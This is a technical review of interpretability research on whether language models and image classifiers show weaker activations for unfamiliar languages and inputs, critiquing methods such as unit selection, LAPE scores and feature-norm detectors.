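Yoo and colleagues (November 2026) made the broadest comparison of norms by language. They measured the norm at layer 32 of Qwen3-32B, around the middle of the network, in 31 languages. The mean ranged from 123.2 for Greek to 183.8 for Chinese. The correlation of 0.679 with web share mentioned earlier is based on these measurements.

The researchers asked Qwen3-32B 50 translated questions in each language, often with an instruction to play one of 30 roles, and recorded activations over the tokens of its answers. When the model writes in Malayalam, it presumably uses words it has learned, so a low norm on those words is weak evidence that they are unfamiliar to it. The result also doesn't show what the norm would be on words that someone else had chosen.

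The measure also depends on whether averaging comes before or after taking the norm. The paper describes its measure as the norm of "a single response's layer-32 activation" and elsewhere describes averaging activations over tokens. So the researchers apparently averaged the token vectors before taking the norm, which can give a smaller value than averaging the tokens' norms. For example, (4, 0) and (0, 4) both have a norm of 4, but their average, (2, 2), has a norm of about 2.8. If the token vectors in Greek answers pointed in more varied directions than those in Chinese answers, Greek would get a lower value even if every token had the same norm.

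Averaging the token vectors before taking the norm may not matter much in practice. If the token vectors in Qwen3-32B were equally long and as closely aligned as the random vectors in Qwen3-8B, averaging first would lower the norm by only about half a percent, far less than the gap between Greek and Chinese. But the figure for Qwen3-8B may not hold at layer 32 of Qwen3-32B. Computing each token's norm before averaging would settle the question.

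Yoo and colleagues ran checks for token fertility, response length and linguistic proximity on other results, but not on the correlation of 0.679. They mainly study what they call the assistant axis, the difference between the model's average activation when it answers normally and when it plays a role. The correlation comes from a further check of whether differences in the overall size of the activations explained differences in the length of that axis.

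| Check | Result it applies to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Token fertility | Length of the assistant axis, and its similarity to the English axis | Web share still predicted both. Fertility no longer predicted length, but it still predicted similarity. |
| Response length, using only the first 96 tokens | Norm, direction and position of the average activation in normal answers | The correlation of the norm with web share went from 0.607 to 0.580. |
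| Linguistic proximity, using similarity of basic vocabulary | Similarity of the assistant axis to the English axis | Web share still predicted similarity, and proximity did not. |

None of these checks applies to the correlation of 0.679. The length check comes closest because it concerns the same kind of norm for a subset of the answers. But it equalizes the number of tokens, not the number of words, and 96 tokens hold less text in a language whose words the tokenizer splits into many pieces. The fertility check suggests that token splitting doesn't affect the length of the axis, but that length is a difference between two averages, and token splitting could affect a norm without affecting such a difference. The proximity check doesn't concern a norm.

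The correlation may also depend on which answers are included. In an appendix on jailbreak prompts (requests designed to get around a model's safety training), Yoo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.786 between the layer-32 norm and web share.

If the norms of individual tokens differ as much as these averages, the difference could affect later layers. An update of length 15 at right angles to a Chinese vector of length 183.8 would turn it by about 5 degrees, while the same size of update would turn a Greek vector of length 123.2 by about 7. The blocks after layer 32 would therefore have somewhat more influence on the Greek vector than on the Chinese one, which is not the effect that "weak response" suggests.

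### Where activity lies in Llama and Mistral

Activation frequency, however, is higher in some units for languages that are rarer in the training data. *Unraveling Babel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B, using 10,000 text samples in each of nine languages. In all four models, groups of units in the shallow and middle layers were active more often for Bengali, Urdu and Hindi than for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

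It would be easy to take this as proof that rare languages get a stronger response, but the method can't show that. Liu and colleagues divided the feed-forward units in each layer into 256 groups with similar weights. For every token, they then did the following:

1. They added up the activations in each group to get a score.
2. They standardized the scores within each layer, by subtracting the layer's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
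3. They ranked all the groups in the model together and counted a fixed number of the highest as active. The number was 800 in the 7B and 8B models and 2,000 in the 70B model.

A model with 32 layers has 8,192 groups, so exactly 9.8% of them count as active on every token in every language. Doubling every activation would not change the result, because the standardization removes differences in overall scale. If groups in the shallow and middle layers are active more often for Bengali, groups in the deep layers must be active less often by the same total amount. The study can therefore show where in the network activity is relatively high, but it can't show how much activity there is overall.

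It also shows how evenly activity is spread among the groups over a large body of text. In Llama 2 7B, 77.4% of groups were active on at least 5% of English tokens, compared with 67.3% for Bengali, 68.5% for Urdu and 70.6% for Hindi. Because average activity is the same in every language, the groups that are often active in Bengali must account for more of the total. This property is different from the sparsity that Jin and colleagues describe. Top-k energy measures concentration within the vector for one token, and a language could use a small set of groups across many texts without having a sparse vector for any single token.

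The size of the gap depends on the cut-off. If a group has to be active on only 1% of tokens, the figures are 91.4% for English, 90.2% for Bengali and 93.3% for French, so French is further from English than Bengali is.

Factors other than rarity may also explain the pattern. Activity was similar among French, Spanish and Portuguese, and among Bengali, Urdu and Hindi. Liu and colleagues suggest that language family, script and shared vocabulary all contribute. Arabic was closer to the South Asian languages, perhaps because they have borrowed many Arabic words and Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script. The comparison covers whole languages and does not separate words that are familiar to the models from unfamiliar ones.

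### Earlier results on sparsity in XGLM

The idea that a rare language might use fewer of a model's units appeared earlier in *Understanding the role of FFNs in driving multilingual behavior in LLMs* (Bhattacharya and Bojar, 2024). The paper studied four XGLM models, whose developers had repeated text from rarer languages during training to give those languages more weight. The languages with sparser activity in one half of the feed-forward blocks (the combinators) were not the ones with sparser activity in the later layers of the other half (the detectors).

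Bhattacharya and Bojar call a layer "sparser" when its units differ more in how often they are active. They gave the models sentences that grew by one word at a time and counted a unit as active whenever its value wasn't zero. A layer is sparse by this measure if one unit is always active and another never is, but not if both are active half the time, even though the average frequency is the same.

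The cut-off also makes the frequencies hard to interpret. XGLM uses the GELU activation function, which turns most negative inputs into small negative numbers instead of zero. Nearly every unit therefore counts as active nearly all the time, and the average frequency for the detectors was close to 1 except near the output. Activations in those layers could be half as large for one language as for another without changing this measure. With a cut-off of "above zero", as in the earlier definition, the small negative values would count as inactive and the frequencies would be lower.

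Bhattacharya and Bojar also introduced a measure called activation flatness, which should be high when a layer's units all have similar values and low when a few stand out. It rescales the layer's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then averages −s log₂ s over the rescaled values s. This doesn't quite work as intended, because the expression is zero at s = 0 and s = 1 and peaks at about 0.37. Flatness is therefore highest when most units lie a little over a third of the way from the lowest value to the highest. For (2, 2, 2, 2), the flattest vector possible, it is undefined because the rescaling divides by zero.

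By this measure, combinator activity became much more peaked around layer 20 in every model. This happened in all the languages, whether or not they were well represented.

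## Choosing which units to measure

Researchers seldom use all the units in a model when they measure response strength. How they choose these units can create a weak response to foreign words or hide one, even if the measure is sound.

### English phrases in Gemma 2 2B

Sin and colleagues found lower activations for rarer languages in Gemma 2 2B by measuring the features of sparse autoencoders rather than the model's own neurons. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of water, and stays at zero for most tokens. The team used autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma 2, with 16,384 features at each of the model's 26 layers.

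They built the comparison in five steps:

1. For each feature, they collected English phrases on which it reached at least 80% of its highest recorded value.
2. They cut each phrase down to seven tokens: the one with the highest activation and three on either side.
3. They translated the results into nine languages with machine translation models, which gave about six million phrases.
4. They averaged each feature's activation over its phrases, separately for each language.
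5. At each layer, they compared a high-resource group (English, Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Italian) with a group of languages that have less text available (Indonesian, Catalan, Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam).

Their formula for the gap is

gap = (mean of high-resource group − mean of other group) / mean of high-resource group × 100%

The gap was 18.06% at layer 0, peaked at 26.27% at layer 6 and was still 19.89% at layer 25, the last.

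Sin and colleagues also report the ratio of each language's activation to that of English, averaged over all layers. These ratios vary far more than one would expect from the gaps. The table lists them alongside the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Language | Activation relative to English | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 49.15% |
| Spanish | 0.57 | 44.57% |
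| Italian | 0.56 | 43.70% |
| Indonesian | 0.43 | 42.30% |
| Catalan | 0.35 | 42.16% |
| Chinese | 0.33 | 40.71% |
| Russian | 0.30 | 40.22% |
| Hindi | 0.12 | 35.85% |
| Malayalam | 0.10 | 29.44% |
| Marathi | 0.05 | 31.54% |

Spanish, Italian, Chinese and Russian average 0.44 of the English level, and the five languages in the other group average 0.21. The difference of 23 percentage points is almost exactly the average of the published gaps, so those gaps are probably simple differences between the two groups. Dividing the difference by the high-resource mean, as the formula requires, would give a gap of more than 50%.

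Activation and accuracy fall together in this table. But Spanish phrases get little more than half the activation of English ones, while accuracy in Spanish is only about 5 points lower. Such a large drop in activation for a language the model handles fairly well suggests that some of the drop comes from how the team chose the phrases.

### How selection creates a gap

Suppose that a feature has a mean activation of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 over all phrases, and that this is true in every language. A researcher picks English phrases on which the feature averages 14 and has them translated. If the activations for phrases and their translations are linearly related, the expected activation for the translations is

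10 + r × (14 − 10)

where r is the correlation between the two, measured over all phrases. For a language with r = 0.8, the translations should average 13.2. For a language with r = 0.4, they should average 11.6. The second language is 12% below the first, although the feature responds equally strongly to both languages overall.

The researcher picked the English phrases for being extreme. A translation shares only part of whatever made them extreme, so it tends to be less extreme. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is also why the children of very tall parents tend to be tall, but less so than their parents.

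The effect would favour Malayalam if the researcher started from Malayalam. With r = 0.4, phrases that averaged 14 in Malayalam would average 11.6 in English translation, and English would appear to have the weaker response. Sin and colleagues chose phrases only in English, so their data can't show whether the gap would reverse.

Selection can have a much larger effect on a real autoencoder feature than in this example. Such a feature is zero on most tokens, so its mean is close to zero, while its activations on the chosen phrases are near its maximum. With a mean of zero, the formula gives a ratio to English of r. If activations on the Malayalam translations had a correlation of 0.1 with those on the English phrases, selection alone would produce the ratio of 0.10 in the table. The paper reports how similar whole activation vectors are between languages, but not these correlations, so it's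 unclear how much of the gap comes from selection.

A low correlation can be a sign of unfamiliarity, because a feature for water won't respond to the Malayalam word for water if the model has never learned that word. But the correlation will also be low if a feature responds to an English word or spelling instead of a meaning, because the translation doesn't contain it. Gemma Scope probably has many such features, since its developers trained the autoencoders mainly on English text, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* notes.

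Bad translation also lowers the correlation. Sin and colleagues acknowledge that machine translation introduces errors, particularly for the rarer languages, and seven tokens cut from the middle of a sentence give a translation system little context. In the example, if half of the Malayalam translations were good, with r = 0.8, and the other half were unrelated to the original, the good ones would average 13.2 and the bad ones 10. The overall average would be 11.6, the same as for r = 0.4, so mistranslating half of the phrases would create the whole 12% gap even if the model understood every Malayalam word.

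A researcher could check this by asking Malayalam speakers which translations in a sample are correct and recomputing the gap for only those. The researcher could instead avoid machine translation by using a collection such as FLORES+, which contains the same sentences in many languages.

### Stronger activations without better answers

Sin and colleagues then tried to close the gap. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to make the activations for translations match those for the English originals, with a penalty for changing the English activations. They report that activations at layer 20 rose by 87.69% for Malayalam, while English activations stayed at about 90% of their original level.

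The reported rises after fine-tuning, like the gaps before it, are probably in percentage points of the English level. Malayalam was 90 points below English before fine-tuning, and its reported rise is 87.69%. Spanish was 43 points below, and its reported rise is 43.71%. For all nine languages, the two numbers differ by no more than about two points. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have brought Malayalam nearly up to the English level. If 87.69% were a relative increase, Malayalam would have risen only from 10% of the English level to about 19%.

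Accuracy in Malayalam changed little. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions, it rose by 1.44 points from 26.34%. These questions usually have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. With 2,497 questions, each score has a sampling error of about 0.9 points, so the improvement may be noise. Accuracy fell on two other tests where guessing gives 25%, from 29.05% to 25.10% on MMLU and from 29.44% to 27.03% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. Sin and colleagues describe the improvements as modest but consistent, which is hard to reconcile with the two declines.

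So activations can rise a great deal while accuracy stays close to chance. This suggests that weak activations don't cause poor answers, even though languages with larger activation gaps had lower ARC-Challenge accuracy before fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.95). Both probably have a common cause, such as how much text in each language the model was trained on.

Fine-tuning strengthened the model's responses directly, without improving its competence in the language. A researcher therefore can't conclude from stronger responses after this kind of training that the model has learned the language. The test leaves open whether a weak response is a useful sign of poor competence in an unaltered model.

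### Localizers from brain research

Researchers who borrow methods from neuroscience also tend to use English text to choose units. The language network is in slightly different places in different people, so neuroscientists find it in each person with a test called a localizer. The person reads sentences and strings of nonwords in a scanner, and the researchers select the places that respond more to the sentences.

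AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, did the same with language models. They gave each model 240 English sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 nonwords, and recorded every unit's activation after each layer. For each unit, they used a t-test to compare the size of its activations for sentences and for nonwords, given how much those activations varied. They called the units with the highest t-values the model's "language network". For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 units in each, the top 1% is about 1,300 units.

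In ten models, setting even the top 0.125% of these units to zero caused a large drop on language tests, while zeroing the same number of random units had very little effect. This is good evidence that the selection finds something important for processing English. However, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) warn in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that zeroing a unit can put a network into a state it never normally enters, in which case the damage doesn't show what the unit does. Random units only partly control for this, because the selected units may have larger activations, so zeroing them would be a bigger change.

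In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) used localized units to measure response strength in a model of the same name, roughly the size of GPT-2 Small. They placed the model's units on a grid and trained neighbouring units to respond alike, as neighbouring cells in the brain often do. Their localizer used 160 sentences and 160 nonword strings. They then measured the mean absolute activation of the selected units on new material: sentences, scrambled sentences, scrambled nonwords, and sentences in which nonwords replaced the content words.

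TopoLM's selected units responded more to sentences than to either kind of nonword material. Unlike the brain's language network, they did not respond more to sentences than to scrambled lists of similar words. A version trained without the grid didn't match the brain's pattern either. The units may therefore respond mainly to known English words, whether or not these form a sentence.

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to Topo-Omni, a model that also processes images and sound. A localizer with English sentences and nonwords selected 622 units. Their selectivity, d′ (the difference between two mean responses divided by their standard deviation), was 1.39, much higher than for units selected for demanding arithmetic (0.54) or for reasoning about other people's beliefs (0.15).

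The same units may not respond to Malayalam, because English sentences differ from nonwords in several ways. They have meaning and grammar, contain common English words, and are usually split into fewer pieces by a tokenizer. A unit that responds to any of these differences can pass the test, but only some of the differences carry over to another language.

Suppose a localizer selects 100 units, of which 40 respond to meaningful text in any language and 60 respond only to common English words. Each unit has an activation of 10 when it responds and 2 when it doesn't. The mean response is 10 for an English sentence and (40 × 10 + 60 × 2) / 100 = 5.2 for a Malayalam sentence that the model understands perfectly. A researcher who saw the response fall by nearly half might conclude that the model hardly knows Malayalam.

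Units chosen for a narrower purpose could have a similar problem. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) looks for the units whose activations differ most in size between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Units chosen this way with English sentences might suit a foreign language with similar grammar better than one with very different grammar. The resulting difference in response strength would be weak evidence of how well the model knows either language.

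Language models may not have a single language network. Hanna and colleagues searched five models for the smallest set of connections that could perform each of ten tasks. The sets for different grammar and vocabulary tasks overlapped little, although a set found with one such task could often help with another. Averaging over "language units" may therefore mix units with different functions, only some of which the model would need to process a foreign word.

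### Neurons that prefer one language

A researcher can instead look for the units that are most active in each language. The usual method is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), a score that is low for neurons active mainly in one or two languages.

To compute it, let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of tokens in each language on which the neuron is active. Dividing each share by their sum gives proportions q₁, q₂ and so on, which add up to 1. The score is

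LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + …)

With two languages, a neuron that is active on 30% of tokens in both has the highest possible score, 0.69. One that is active on 30% of Hindi tokens and 1% of English tokens has a score of 0.14.

The score depends only on the proportions, so a neuron that is active on 3% of Hindi tokens and 0.1% of English ones also gets 0.14. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) excludes rarely active neurons by keeping only those whose activation frequency in at least one language is in the top 5% of all recorded frequencies. It applies the method to 21 languages in four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data was about 5% non-English.

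The table shows how many neurons in Llama 3.1 were counted as specific to each of eight languages, using the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. It also shows the model's accuracy on Belebele, a reading test with four options per question.

| Language | Language-specific neurons | Reading accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 84.7% |
| French | 269 | 76.4% |
| Dutch | 363 | 75.0% |
| Afrikaans | 455 | 69.0% |
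| Maltese | 617 | 54.2% |
| Chinese | 681 | 77.9% |
| Hindi | 781 | 67.0% |
| Tibetan | 1,492 | 31.6% |

As in the earlier counts, English has the fewest specific neurons in this model and in the other three. Tibetan has about 24 times as many, although the model's reading accuracy in Tibetan is not far above guessing.

Martins and Dunn (2026) report in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* that the researchers who devised LAPE also found few neurons specific to English, and suggested that English acts as a default language because it dominates the training data. A neuron that is active on both English and other languages gets a high LAPE score and is not counted as language-specific, so the count measures how separate a language's processing is, not how much activity the language produces. A foreign language may therefore use different units rather than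 use the same units less.

Related languages share many of their language-specific neurons. Swedish and Danish have 290 in common in Llama 3.1, more than two thirds of each set. Chinese, Tibetan and Hindi share very few with languages written in Latin letters. Even if a model performed equally well in Danish and Tibetan, units chosen with Swedish could respond more strongly to Danish.

The neurons that LAPE selects for a language depend heavily on its script, so "Hindi-specific" is not quite the right name for a neuron selected with Hindi text. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* uses LAPE to select units for languages written in their usual script and in Latin letters. The overlap between the two sets, as a share of all units in either set, was typically below 0.3. (Two sets of 100 units with an overlap of 0.3 have about 46 in common.) Overlap with the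 units for English was close to zero. Shuffling the words changed the selection much less, and the overlap often stayed above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts.

So the selected units respond largely to the script or to particular words, and very little to sentence structure. Someone who chose units using text in Malayalam script and then tested *vellam* in Latin letters might get a weak response just because the script changed. Larger models that understood text in Latin letters better showed the same split, so poor understanding alone doesn't explain it.

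Choosing a layer also determines which units are measured. Gurgurov and colleagues found most of Llama 3.1's language-specific neurons in layers 17 to 28 of 32, while earlier studies of older models found them near both the beginning and the end. Measuring the middle layers might avoid language-specific neurons if those layers represent meaning in a way that doesn't depend on language.

Martins and Dunn tested that idea in Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, with matching sentences from European Parliament debates in Portuguese, Spanish and French. They averaged the vectors for each language and checked which average each sentence was closest to. At layers 1, 8 and 16, 98% or 99% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language. This shows that the middle of this network was not neutral between languages, although the test measured the positions of the vectors and not the strength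 of responses.

### An audit of 17 models

Researchers looking for each language's own units must still decide what makes a unit important for a language. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), Wu, Zhao and Chen show that a lot can depend on this decision. They compared Chinese and English in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters.

They ranked neurons on 32 sentences in each language, set the top fraction to zero and measured the change in prediction error on 12 other sentences. They counted a set of Chinese neurons as selective if removing it hurt prediction in Chinese significantly more than in English, and tested English neurons in the same way. In one example from Llama 3.1 8B, removing the Chinese neurons increased the error on a Chinese sentence by 10.7 nats per token, a huge amount, and on an English sentence by only 0.5. (A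 nat is a unit of surprise. An increase of 10.7 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability about 44,000 times lower.)

Chinese neurons were selective in all 17 models, but English neurons were selective in only five, which fits the small number of English-specific neurons in Llama 3.1. A language that makes up a large part of the training data may rely more on shared neurons, so that removing its most important neurons damages other languages as well. Consistent with this, Chinese selectivity was lower in each of the seven Qwen models, which come from a Chinese company, than in any of the ten others. The model families also differ in other ways, so this pattern is only suggestive.

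Wu and colleagues got that result by ranking each neuron by its activation multiplied by the gradient, the rate at which the prediction error changes when the activation changes. They also ranked neurons in nine of the models by how much more active they were in one language than in the other. With this ranking, Chinese neurons were selective in seven models, and English neurons were also selective in seven. Since the counts are equal, it would be more accurate to say that the asymmetry disappears than that it "flips", as Wu and colleagues say.

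The two rankings can disagree because a highly active neuron can have little effect on the output. For instance, a neuron with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.1 on the first ranking, while a neuron with an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.5. Ranking by activation would reverse their order. The neurons that respond most to Chinese can therefore differ from those that matter most for Chinese, and a weak response in one set doesn't imply a weak response in the other.

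The audit also examined single neurons that seemed to respond selectively to a concept, such as Paris. In a representative model, their d′ was about 6 on the data used to find them but about 2 on new data. Among hundreds of thousands of neurons, some will look selective by chance, and choosing the highest-scoring ones favours these. If a researcher chooses units using a set of English sentences and then reports their response to the same sentences, chance inflates the English figure but not the Malayalam one.

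The other result concerns neurons that respond to the size of a number. When the researchers selected neurons by their linear correlation with the number, every selected neuron's activation rose or fell steadily with it. When they allowed curved relationships, they found neurons in every model that responded most to numbers in the middle of the range. Similarly, a researcher who picks units whose activation rises steadily with a word's familiarity would miss any that peak at intermediate familiarity. Brain scans of polyglots are a reason to look for this pattern.

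### A procedure for choosing units

These problems suggest the following procedure for comparing a native language with a foreign one:

1. Split the text in each language into two parts. Use one to choose units and the other only to measure them.
2. Choose a set of units with English, and then another of the same size with Malayalam, using the same rule. Use text that people wrote in each language, or translations that speakers have checked.
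3. Measure the response to both languages in both sets, and in sets of random units from the same layers.
4. Report the response over all units too, layer by layer.
5. Repeat the analysis with a different selection rule and different numbers of units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, for example, uses the top 1% in its main experiments and checks the key results with 0.5% and 5%.

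The table shows why units chosen using English are not enough. Their mean response is 10 to English and 4 to Malayalam in both invented cases, so they cannot distinguish the cases.

| Units measured | English text | Malayalam text, case A | Malayalam text, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen with English | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Chosen with Malayalam | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| All units | 6 | 6 | 4 |

In case A, Malayalam activates different units from English, but the overall response is just as strong. In case B, the response to Malayalam is weaker overall, even in the units chosen with Malayalam. Each set of units favours the language that the researcher used to choose it, so the fairest comparison is between each language's response in its own set. That response is 10 for both languages in case A, but 10 for English and 5 for Malayalam in case B, so only case B has a weak response to explain.

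## Whether unfamiliar inputs weaken activations in general

If the response to Malayalam is still weaker after a fair choice of units, unfamiliarity would be a natural explanation, provided that neural networks generally respond weakly to inputs unlike their training data. Researchers first studied this in image classifiers, where they found that unfamiliar images often produce weaker activations, but some produce stronger ones. The closest evidence from language models concerns sparsity.

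### Missing features in image classifiers

An image classifier turns a picture into a vector of features and calculates a score for each class it has learned, such as cats or trucks. Each score is a weighted sum of the features, usually plus a constant. The feature norm is the norm of this vector.

Training a classifier to give correct answers high probabilities tends to increase the feature norm, but only for images like those in the training data. Suppose there are only two classes, and a picture of a cat scores 2 for cats and 0 for trucks. The probability of "cat" is then 88%. Doubling the feature vector doubles the scores (ignoring the constants) and raises the probability to 98%. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) uses the resulting difference in norm to detect unfamiliar images. The method first has to find the part of the network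 where the difference is largest, so the norm is apparently not equally useful everywhere.

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposed that detectors of unfamiliar inputs that rely on a classifier's scores pick up the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested it on all ten. At one cut-off for counting a feature as active, images from the six known classes activated about 10 features on average, while images from the other four activated about 6. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) found that the feature vectors of unfamiliar images cluster around a single point.

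To find out which features were missing, Dietterich and Guyer identified those that depend on the main object in each picture by blurring the object and leaving the background sharp. In another network, trained on eight kinds of object, the features that normally count in favour of a class and weaken when the object is blurred explained nearly all the variation in the top score for unknown objects. In the image with the lowest top score, these features reduced that score by 6.2 compared with a typical image of the class. Features that count against the class and become more active when the object is missing reduced it by another 1.1, so even here some units can respond more strongly when something familiar is absent.

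The same experiment shows the method's main weakness. With sharp images, the top score separated known from unknown objects with an AUC of 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, the AUC fell to 0.54. The blurred known objects produced much the same weak response as unknown ones, just as garbled native speech and Tamil produced similar responses in the brain scans. The method can also miss an unknown object when a familiar one elsewhere in the picture keeps the top score high.

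### How training could weaken the response

Kang, Setlur and colleagues proposed a more general mechanism in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023). Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which stretches some directions more than others. Training aligns the weights with directions that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar input lies partly outside these directions, so the layer amplifies it less.

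Suppose a layer multiplies the first entry of a vector by 3 and the second by 0.5. The first direction is common in the training data and the second is rare. The table shows how two such layers change three inputs, each with a norm of 1.

| | Common direction (1, 0) | Mixture (0.6, 0.8) | Rare direction (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm after one layer | 3 | 1.84 | 0.5 |
| Norm after two layers | 9 | 5.40 | 0.25 |
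| Norm after two layers, with RMS normalization between them | 4.24 | 4.14 | 0.71 |

Without normalization, the gap between the common and rare directions grows from a factor of 6 to a factor of 36. A network with many layers could shrink the activations for an unfamiliar input to almost zero.

The output then depends mostly on the biases, the constants each layer adds regardless of its input. If the bias is (1, 1), one layer turns the common input into (4, 1) and the rare one into (1, 1.5). An input of zeros would give (1, 1), so the output for the rare input is already close to what the network would produce with no input.

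Kang and colleagues found that this constant output is often close to the best single output for the whole training set. For example, if 70% of the training images were cats and 30% were dogs, the best constant output would be a 70% probability of "cat" for every image. By the same reasoning, a language model that ignored its input would do best to give each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the training data.

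To test the mechanism, the researchers rotated handwritten digits and added noise to photographs. The more they altered the images, the smaller the activations became in the later layers. A smaller share of each activation vector's length also lay along the directions that the next layer amplified most. They saw the same trends in a larger network when they replaced photographs with sketches and other renditions.

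This is good evidence for image classifiers, but in a transformer, normalization prevents the gap from compounding. In the last row of the table, the rare input is still a factor of 6 below the common input, but the mixture is almost level with it. The first layer turned the mixture towards the common direction, and normalization then restored its length. Kang and colleagues saw similar trends in small image networks with layer normalization, so normalization doesn't necessarily remove the effect. But a foreign word probably shares some directions with familiar text, which makes the mixture the more realistic case.

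A transformer block adds its output to the residual stream, so a weak output would leave the token's vector nearly unchanged rather than shrink it towards zero. The constant output is also harder to explain in Llama models, because their attention and feed-forward blocks have no biases.

The only text experiment by Kang and colleagues provides little evidence on this question. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify Amazon reviews and tested it on reviews by other people. Its outputs moved towards the constant answer. But to make the test data more different, they kept only the reviews the model had classified wrongly. A model is often unsure about the cases it gets wrong, even when the text is typical, so this selection could produce much of the result. The experiment also measured the model's outputs, not the size of its activations.

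Kang and colleagues add a mathematical argument for simplified networks, which have no attention, normalization or residual stream. In very deep and wide networks of this kind, training produces weight matrices that pass on little more than one direction. They prove that the output can become very small for inputs outside that direction. The claim that unfamiliar inputs usually lie outside it is a hypothesis, and it fails for some inputs.

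### Unfamiliar inputs with strong responses

Kang and colleagues themselves found two exceptions. One was a set of handwritten digits they had altered to mislead a classifier. These produced larger activations than ordinary digits at every layer, perhaps because the alterations pushed the inputs towards directions that the weights amplify.

The other exception involved a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces reduced activations in one of its layers, but adding random specks increased them. The network also estimated higher ages for the speckled faces. Kang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the speckled faces were unfamiliar but contained a strong version of a familiar pattern. An invented word such as *blick* could likewise produce a strong response because it resembles real words in form.

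Classifiers can also be confident about unfamiliar images. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reports that rejecting low-confidence answers helps somewhat, but doesn't solve the problem of fooling images, which are unrecognisable to people but get confident labels. With natural images, errors are most likely when a new category closely resembles a known one. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap".

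Exceptions are common enough in modern networks that the norm is unreliable as a general test. Müller and Hein (2025) compared 44 pretrained image models in *Mahalanobis++* and argue that the earlier finding of smaller norms for unfamiliar images came mostly from simple networks with very long training and does not hold generally. In some ready-made models, unfamiliar images had larger norms than familiar ones.

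They also found that norms can vary widely between familiar classes. This caused errors in a common detector, which measures how far an image's feature vector is from the average vector of each known class. In one model, vectors with large norms tended to be far from every average, whether or not the image was familiar. Many unfamiliar images had fairly small norms, so the detector classified them as familiar. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length before measuring the distance improved this detector in 41 of the 44 models.

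Pictures of a single colour also often produced small activations, which Müller and Hein attribute to their lack of variation. The equivalent in text might be the fragments a tokenizer splits Malayalam words into, since each fragment carries little meaning by itself.

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) likewise found no consistent pattern in the literature. Some detectors rely on unknown images having smaller feature norms, while at least one relies on them having larger norms. The paper points out that some known classes have smaller norms than unknown images and others have larger ones.

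They argue that score-based detectors miss new features because each class score gives many features a weight close to zero. An unknown object can activate these features strongly without much effect on the score. In one example, the top score averaged 8.96 for images of a known class and 8.14 for unknown images that the network assigned to that class. The unknown images were the most confident errors, so the gap would probably be wider for a random selection. Although the scores were similar, the feature vectors of the two groups looked clearly different.

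A weak class score therefore doesn't imply weak activity in the features used to compute it. Similarly, a weak response in units chosen with English text doesn't imply a weak response in the rest of a language model.

### Sparser states for harder tasks

Jin and colleagues, whose study was accepted at the NeurIPS 2026 conference, looked for a general effect in language models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They took the vector for the last token of a prompt after the final layer and measured its sparsity, mainly with Top-k energy (the share of the squared length in the largest entries). They made the task harder in four ways:

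| Kind of difficulty | What they varied |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | The difficulty of mathematics problems |
| Answer options | 10, 15 or 20 options for the same question |
| Conflicting knowledge | Whether the prompt contradicted a fact that the model had probably learned |
| Context length | About 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of background for the same question |

The vector became sparser in all four cases. With conflicting knowledge, for example, the share of squared length in the largest 5% of entries rose by about 6 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B.

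None of these changes makes the individual words unfamiliar. A difficult mathematics problem can use the same words as an easy one, and 64,000 tokens of background can be ordinary English. The changes also overlap. For instance, adding ten answer options makes a prompt longer, and longer prompts gave sparser vectors in the fourth test.

MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems in five levels of difficulty. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between level and sparsity had an absolute value above 0.89 on all three measures (the signs differ because one measure falls as sparsity rises). These correlations appear to use the average for each level, which removes most of the variation between individual problems.

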